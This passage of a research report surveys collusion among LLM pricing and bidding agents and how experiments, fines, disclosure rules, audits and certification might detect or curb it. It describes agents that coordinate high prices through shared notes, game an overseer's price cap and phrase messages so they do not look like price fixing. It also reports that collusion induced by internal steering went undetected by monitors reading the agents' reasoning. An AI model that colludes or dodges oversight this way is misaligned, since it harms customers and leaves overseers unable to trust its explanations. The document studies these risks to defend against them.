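Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found far higher correlations between models from different developers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of each of 568 events. A model's error was its estimate minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

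Xu and colleagues say their own results differ because forecasting has a right answer that all good models approach, whereas bidding leaves more room for individual strategy. Spiro's way of measuring errors can also produce a high correlation between unrelated forecasts. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and each answers 30 or 70 percent at random. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because each event that happens makes both forecasts too low. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

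Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. Models appeared strongly correlated when the analysis accounted only for how good each model was, but most of the correlation disappeared once it also accounted for question difficulty. This correction can hide a real similarity, however. When the data included only OpenAI's models, the analysis treated their shared mistakes as a sign of hard questions. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation, so every measure of correlation depends on what the analyst counts as independent.

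Comparing same-model and different-model pairs directly is more informative, because both figures come from the same questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, did this with four small models that had to choose the true answer from two. The correlation of errors was 0.68 for same-model pairs and 0.40 for different-model pairs. For a Llama model, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. Both effects have the same direction as in the bidding experiment, but the correlations are much larger.

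Shared errors can also hurt the firms that make them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own independent ranking, it might have found a better candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

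They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers to use it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. In the auction, by contrast, the bidders can gain from correlated bids while the seller loses. The harm in hiring may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

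### Block builders with several identities

Xu and colleagues studied bidding on Ethereum to find out how correlated bidders are in a real market. Ethereum is a public blockchain that adds a block of transactions to its record every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have them used. The proposer, whose turn it is to add a block, normally takes the highest bid. This auction is called MEV-Boost, and mike (2026) estimates in *ePBS, distilled* that it supplies about 90 percent of Ethereum's blocks. The builders in these data don't run language models.

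The data cover 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. Among pairs that had bid in at least 1,000 of the same auctions, the most correlated 5 percent had residual correlations above 0.91. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the bids at random, that cutoff was 0.05. Using more rounds for the same pairs hardly changed the real correlations, so small samples do not explain them.

Many of these pairs are a single firm bidding under two identities, which is lawful and common. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) reports that the builder Titan had publicly listed 15 of its keys, the codes that identify bidders. In earlier data, *Multi-block MEV* (2023) matched most of 132 keys to about eight builders. In the closest matches that Xu and colleagues describe, both identities belonged to the same operator and almost never outbid each other. These pairs had correlations of up to 0.992,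 so a test for conspiracy would flag them first.

Among pairs with no known common operator, 5 percent had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at the same times lowered this cutoff to 0.50. A test that wrongly flags at most 5 percent of honest pairs would therefore need a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. The language-model agents' correlation was 0.053, about a tenth of the lower threshold, so such a test would not detect them.

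Part of this background correlation probably comes from the auction's design. As mike explains, builders can watch the highest bid in real time and adjust their own. Rivals who react to the same highest bid will tend to move together even if they share no owner or software. In a sealed-bid auction, honest bidders' bids may be much less correlated, which would make a suspicious pair easier to find.

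### Counting decision-makers

Because common operation and conspiracy can produce the same pattern of bids, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal bidders, so an index of 0.10 is equivalent to ten equal bidders. In the table, a bidder's share is how often it had the leading bid on a single day.

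| What counts as one bidder | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Each known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Each known operator, with closely matching bidders merged | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Most of the change comes from knowing who operates each identity. Bids alone identify operators less reliably. At one setting, grouping bidders by correlation split one operator's five identities across groups and put two separate operators in the same group. Operator records are also incomplete, covering only 24 of the 48 builders active that day.

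A seller dealing with language-model agents could ask each bidder which model it uses, but would still have to decide how to count two firms on the same model. Begin and colleagues use a formula for the effective number of independent forecasters among N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Under the formula, two agents count as 1.2 independent agents at the same-model forecasting correlation of 0.68, and as 1.9 at the bidding correlation of 0.053. The formula describes how much averaging forecasts helps, so it is only a rough guide to auctions. Still, treating two firms as one bidder because they use the same model would greatly exaggerate the effect that Xu and colleagues measured.

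### Is this collusion?

Xu and colleagues define a conspiracy as any dependence between the unexplained parts of bidders' bids, so two firms that unknowingly chose the same model would count as conspirators. The firms have no agreement, and neither would punish the other for bidding more, so this is neither explicit collusion nor tacit collusion in the narrow sense. It might be tacit collusion in the broad sense if the correlation raised the bidders' profits above the competitive level.

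Firms can also have good reasons for correlated decisions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers sellers whose private information about demand is correlated with their rivals'. Setting prices based on that information is not collusion, and the paper argues that regulation has to allow it. What the language-model agents did is more accurately called "correlated bidding." "Collusion" would fit better if firms chose a common model to lower their bids together, or if a supplier's software gave up one client's profit to protect another's.

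Some evidence of the second case comes from a real market, though not from language models. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries that sell stored power in Australia's electricity market. Software from companies such as Tesla and Fluence places many of their bids. After a 2025 reform made more information about stored energy public, the timing of bid changes had a correlation of 0.35 for batteries in the same region with the same software provider, and 0.04 for those with different providers.

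Eschenbaum points out that software serving each owner separately could produce this pattern, because it would apply the same forecasts to all its clients. He therefore recalculated market prices as if one battery had offered more power during the evening peak. In some cases the owner would have earned more, but the lower price would have reduced the profits of rival owners' batteries on the same software. The actual bids were most consistent with software that gave those rivals' profits almost as much weight as the owner's own.

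This happened only where a provider controlled more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity that was close to setting the price. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of batteries with other providers, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. The test doesn't show whether anyone designed the software to protect rival owners, but it gives evidence of joint profit-seeking, which correlation alone could not. The test also required much more data than a record of bids, including the exact rules for calculating prices and an estimate of what each battery's stored energy was worth.

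## How isolation is tested and what else can prevent collusion

Suppose two agents bid for a similar item every week, and the seller keeps receiving low bids. An experimenter can look for the cause by repeating the auction with one thing removed each time, such as the agents' messages or their notes. If the bids rise, whatever was removed was probably helping to keep them low. If the bids stay low, it may have played no part, or the agents may have found a substitute.

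### One change at a time

| Change | Explanation it tests | What could still keep bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Remove messages | The agents agree by message | Agreements through shared notes or web pages |
| Give each agent its own notes | They agree through shared text | Agreements already copied into private notes, and responses to past bids |
| Wipe the private notes | Old plans or agreements keep bids low | Plans that the agents rebuild from the public bids |
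| Hide the rival's past bids | Each agent responds to the other's bids | Clues from an agent's own wins and losses, and common habits |
| Run one agent on a different model | Common weights help the agents coordinate | Common instructions, or two models with similar habits |
| Change the temperature | The bids match because they vary so little | Any strategy that works despite some randomness |
| Compare with simulated competitors | Bids this low are normal in this market | Every possible cause of the remaining gap |

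Agents that lose one channel may switch to another, so the experimenter should leave messages off while separating the notes. The experimenter can then start each later change from the same isolated agents. The list includes temperature because Xu and colleagues found slightly correlated bids between same-model agents at a low temperature, but not at the usual setting.

For the last comparison, the experimenter replaces the agents with simple programs that see the same information and choose the bid with the highest expected profit in the current round. Bidders that are competing may still bid below the theoretical competitive level while they learn about each other, so simulated bids can be a fairer standard than that level. Q-learning programs like those of Banchio and Skrzypacz would be a poor choice because they can also end up bidding low.

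*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by whether the agents would punish each other, and none of these changes shows that. To test it, an experimenter could save the auction at one round and continue it many times from there, forcing agent A to outbid agent B once in half of the copies. If A earns more in total in those copies than in the others, B's response is too weak to deter A from outbidding.

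### A hypothetical result for two bidders

The figures in this table are invented. Two bidders each value the item at 10. Each row gives the average winning bid in the last 50 of 300 rounds, over 20 runs, with a margin of error of ±0.4.

The last column shows whether an agent can still bid well. A single agent bids against a program that picks a number at random between 0 and 10. A bid of b wins with probability b/10, so the expected profit is (10 − b) × b/10, which is highest at a bid of 5. The column gives how often the agent settles close to 5.

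| Hypothetical setup | Average winning bid | Single agent finds the best bid |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and shared notes | 3.0 | 12 of 12 |
| Shared notes only | 3.1 | 12 of 12 |
| Isolated agents with private notes | 6.0 | 12 of 12 |
| Isolated, notes wiped after every round | 7.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Isolated, rival's past bids hidden | 9.3 | 12 of 12 |
| Isolated, B on a different model | 6.2 | 12 of 12 with either model |
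| Isolated, temperature 0.3 instead of 1 | 5.9 | 12 of 12 |
| Simulated competitors | 9.5 | – |

Removing the messages changed almost nothing, but the winning bid doubled once the agents also lost the shared notes. The notes had apparently been enough for them to coordinate without messages. Giving messages back to the isolated agents would show whether messages alone are also enough.

The isolated agents still bid 3.5 less than the simulated competitors. If their notes were empty at the start, they can't have made an agreement in words. Hiding the past bids removed nearly all of this gap without making a single agent bid worse, so the low bids depended on what the agents could see of each other. Tacit collusion would produce this result, but so would two agents that each used the other's bids to judge what the item should cost and never tried a higher one. Forcing one agent to outbid the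 other would help distinguish these two explanations.

In the row with wiped notes, bids rose by 1.9. The rise may only reflect poor bidding, because a single agent with nobody to collude with failed half the time without notes. It is therefore not clear evidence that the notes contained a collusive plan.

The last two changes to the agents didn't measurably change the average bid, so shared weights don't seem to be the main cause for this pair of models. But averages can't show whether bids are correlated.

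### What an agent loses without its notes

The 6 of 12 in the hypothetical table comes from a test Fish and colleagues ran with a single GPT-4 seller. They counted a run as successful if the seller's price settled within 5 percent of the most profitable price over the last 100 of 300 rounds. They also tried erasing the agent's plans and insights separately.

| Files the program erased after every round | Runs that found the best price |
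|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans | 11 of 12 |
| Both | 6 of 12 |

Either file alone was almost enough. A drop as large as the one seen when both were gone would occur by chance in only about one in 70 experiments. Erasing the files removed the agent's own account of what it had tried and what it meant to try next. The agent could still see the last 100 rounds of prices and profits, and Fish and colleagues still had it write the notes before erasing them, so that it had the same opportunity to think.

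Suppose two sellers' prices fall from 1.80 to 1.60 when an experimenter erases their notes. The sellers may have lost the plan that kept prices high, or they may have become worse at finding profitable prices. To check which happened, the experimenter can run a single seller under the same restriction. The experimenter can also do less lasting damage by having a program wipe the notes once and then letting the agents rebuild them, as in the *Sticky Collusion* experiments.

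Erasing an agent's memory is more useful as a test than as a safeguard, because although customers benefit from lower prices, a firm would have good reason to give its agent the notes back.

### A prohibition compared with fines

Regulators and marketplaces can also leave the channels open and try to change how agents use them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions in Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms can divide two products between them. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's prompt contained an unenforced written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the firms' quantities and market shares and penalised signs of market division.

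A firm's first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and eventually a suspension during which it could produce nothing. A firm that moved back towards competition could earn credits that reduced its fines. Every round, the agents read a notice with their current status and advice on how to improve it.

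A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the products raises a firm's profit by about 356 per round, to 1,800. If the program catches half of these rounds, the fine has to be at least 712. A fine of 35 percent of the firm's profit would be 630, which is slightly too little, and a fine of 75 percent would be 1,350, which is enough.

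Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. They scored each run from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
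| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference to the average score. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast pairs but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini pairs. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs, although few firms complied from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

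The experiment is strong evidence that penalties can change what agents do, but weaker evidence that customers benefit. The program penalised the same patterns that the score measures, so agents could improve their score without charging less. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice in the notices.

### A warning, hidden damages and a third seller

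*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, by Abdullah Garra, measures prices directly and bases its collusion index on them instead of on profits. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents played Fish and colleagues' pricing game, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and safeguard. The results below are for the profit prompt.

| Safeguard | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
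|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. It helped, but six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, prices were below the competitive level even without a safeguard.

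The damages worked better, even though nobody told the agents about them. The program kept a running total of each firm's overcharges, where an overcharge is the price minus the competitive price, multiplied by the units sold. Each round, it reduced the total by 10 percent and added 15 percent of the new overcharge. It then multiplied the total by a probability of detection and deducted the result from the firm's profit.

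If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92 for a long time, each overcharges by about 16.5 per round, and the running total levels off at about 24.7. The probability of detection is then 0.66, so each firm loses 16.3 per round. This reduces its profit from 33.75 to 17.4, which is less than the 22.29 it would earn by competing.

However, the probability stays at 0.02 as long as average prices are steady and at most a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Two firms that both charged 1.56 would lose almost nothing in damages and earn about 25.8 each. The agents' average price of 1.51 was within this low-probability range. A real regulator would also need a good estimate of the competitive price, whereas the simulation provided the exact price.

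The third seller was a program that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to 1.39 and the monopoly price to 1.56. The agents priced below even the new competitive price, so they didn't just return to normal competition. A regulator who wanted to copy this safeguard would have to find or create a real competitor.

### Reading what agents write

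Language-model agents explain their decisions, so an overseer could try to catch collusion by reading their explanations. In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (2026), Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight in a two-seller market. The overseer either only recorded the agents' decisions, asked for one revision, or blocked prices.

No method worked best for every model. Blocking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under all three methods. In its notes, GPT-5.4 mini treated the overseer's limit as a maximum to stay just under, while Claude presented it as something it had discovered about the market. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public explanations and a form on which they could report their own conduct. The form was the clearest of the three, but none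 reliably showed how the agent understood the rule.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether agents' explanations match what they do. (This is not the Lee who mixed models in four-seller markets.) They had another language model list the causes that an agent gave for its prices, then used statistical tests to see which factors predicted those prices. In three-seller markets, GPT-5's account of which rivals it was watching matched its behavior perfectly, but the model still charged more than the competitive price. An accurate explanation may not help an overseer much, because sellers that are competing also watch their rivals' prices.

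Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough by itself to catch collusion. It may still catch some cases, since the reasoning from the most collusive of their nine models accurately described an intent to cooperate.

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adjusted the internal computations of DeepSeek-R1 agents and could make them either extremely collusive or highly competitive. Seven language models that judged the agents' written reasoning could not detect the change. The correlation was 0.025, indistinguishable from zero, according to the conference slides. A firm or supplier could therefore make an agent more collusive without the change showing in its explanations.

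Reading the agents' messages has a similar weakness. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, some sellers facing an overseer chose wording that would not look like price fixing.

### Disclosure rules and different models

A marketplace can also decide what agents learn about each other. Hiding rivals' past prices roughly halved the markup in Bichler and colleagues' pricing market. In Erdogan and colleagues' double auction, traders achieved a smaller share of the possible gains from trade when they saw exact private values and costs instead of rankings, but the loss varied widely between models. The share fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7 agents, from 98.9 to 91.0 percent for GPT-5.1, and from 93.6 to 92.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

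The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. For Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, trades between these pairs could have produced more than 99 percent of the possible gains, but many buyers offered less than their seller asked. Mixing models did not solve the problem, since all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried also did better with rankings.

More disclosure wasn't always harmful, since exact figures led several models to complete more trades when the last worthwhile trade had only a small margin. These auctions can't show how disclosure affects collusion, but they suggest that publishing everything can backfire and that a marketplace should test a disclosure rule with the models its traders use.

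Using different models is a weaker safeguard against collusion than it sounds. Without rules, mixed-model pairs in *Institutional AI* averaged a collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for same-model pairs. Lee also found no clear reduction on average.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who could apply it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's context | The firm | Vary from higher prices to prices below the competitive level |
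| Monitoring | The evidence of collusion | The firm, marketplace or regulator | Misses some collusion if it relies on what agents write |
| Penalties | The profit from collusion | A marketplace or regulator | Cut severe market division from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs |
| Disclosure rules | What agents know about each other | A marketplace | Hiding rivals' prices lowered markups in one pricing market |
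| Different models | The weights | The firms, or a regulator | No reliable reduction |

Penalties have the best results because they make collusion less profitable whatever its cause. They still depend on monitoring, since somebody has to decide when to impose them. Instructions are easy enough to add anyway, but a firm needs to check their effect. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid tacit collusion, its prices fell below the competitive level. Riemer and colleagues found that similar instructions to DeepSeek-R1 either changed little or raised prices further.

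### Auditing prices

A regulator could judge agents by the prices they charge, without considering intent. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose doing this by auditing the data that a seller's pricing software collects, with the kind of audit that Xu and colleagues examined for bidders. Profitable price cuts that the seller passed up would suggest collusion, because a seller that competes well could have gained little by changing its prices.

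In the two-seller market where the competitive price is 4, suppose both sellers charge 5.50 and earn 20.25 each. If the audit holds the rival's price at 5.50, each seller fails, because it could have earned 22.78 by charging about 4.38. If both charge 4, neither could have earned more at another price, so both pass.

The audit applies to any kind of software and leaves firms free to choose their own. It also suits tacit collusion because it doesn't require proof of an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) interprets the audit as the basis for a per se rule, under which failing it would itself be the violation.

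The same paper shows that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. In the example, a seller whose unit cost is 1 would only need to claim a cost of 3.25 to make 5.50 look like its best response to the rival. Auditors would therefore have to check costs as well as prices.

The original audit also required sellers to try every price from time to time, because otherwise nobody could know what those prices would have earned. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst case that fits the data. An agent that is merely bad at pricing could still fail the audit, since it also misses profitable price changes. This may be acceptable for protecting customers, but it would be a harsh basis for accusing a seller of price fixing.

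### Certifying agents beforehand

Riemer and colleagues argue that firms should have to show that a reasoning agent competes before they let it make market decisions. A certifier would test the agent in simulated markets similar to the one it will enter. Until it passed, regulators would assume that it colludes.

Riemer and colleagues mainly argue that enforcement after the fact needs evidence, and these agents may leave none. The firm's instructions can forbid collusion, the agent's reasoning can look innocent, and high prices can have other causes. They add that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people partly because people find it hard to sustain, and AI agents may not.

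One answer to the objection that simulated markets are too simple is that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. An agent that colludes in a bare simulation may well do so in practice. This is plausible for some markets, but others have changing costs, new entrants and customers who bargain. A simulation could therefore overstate or understate the risk of collusion.

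A harder problem is deciding what the certificate covers. In Garra's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed with the undercutting prompt, which produced prices below the competitive level, and failed with the profit prompt. A certificate for the model alone would therefore be almost meaningless. A useful certificate would also have to cover the instructions, the form of memory and the market information, and a firm would need a new one whenever it changed any of these.

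How much an agent colludes also depends on its rivals. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini agents captured more of the monopoly profit together than either did against copies of itself, so a certifier who tested an agent only against copies could underestimate the risk. Certification could screen out agents that collude in most tests, but regulators would still have to audit prices once the agents faced their actual competitors.
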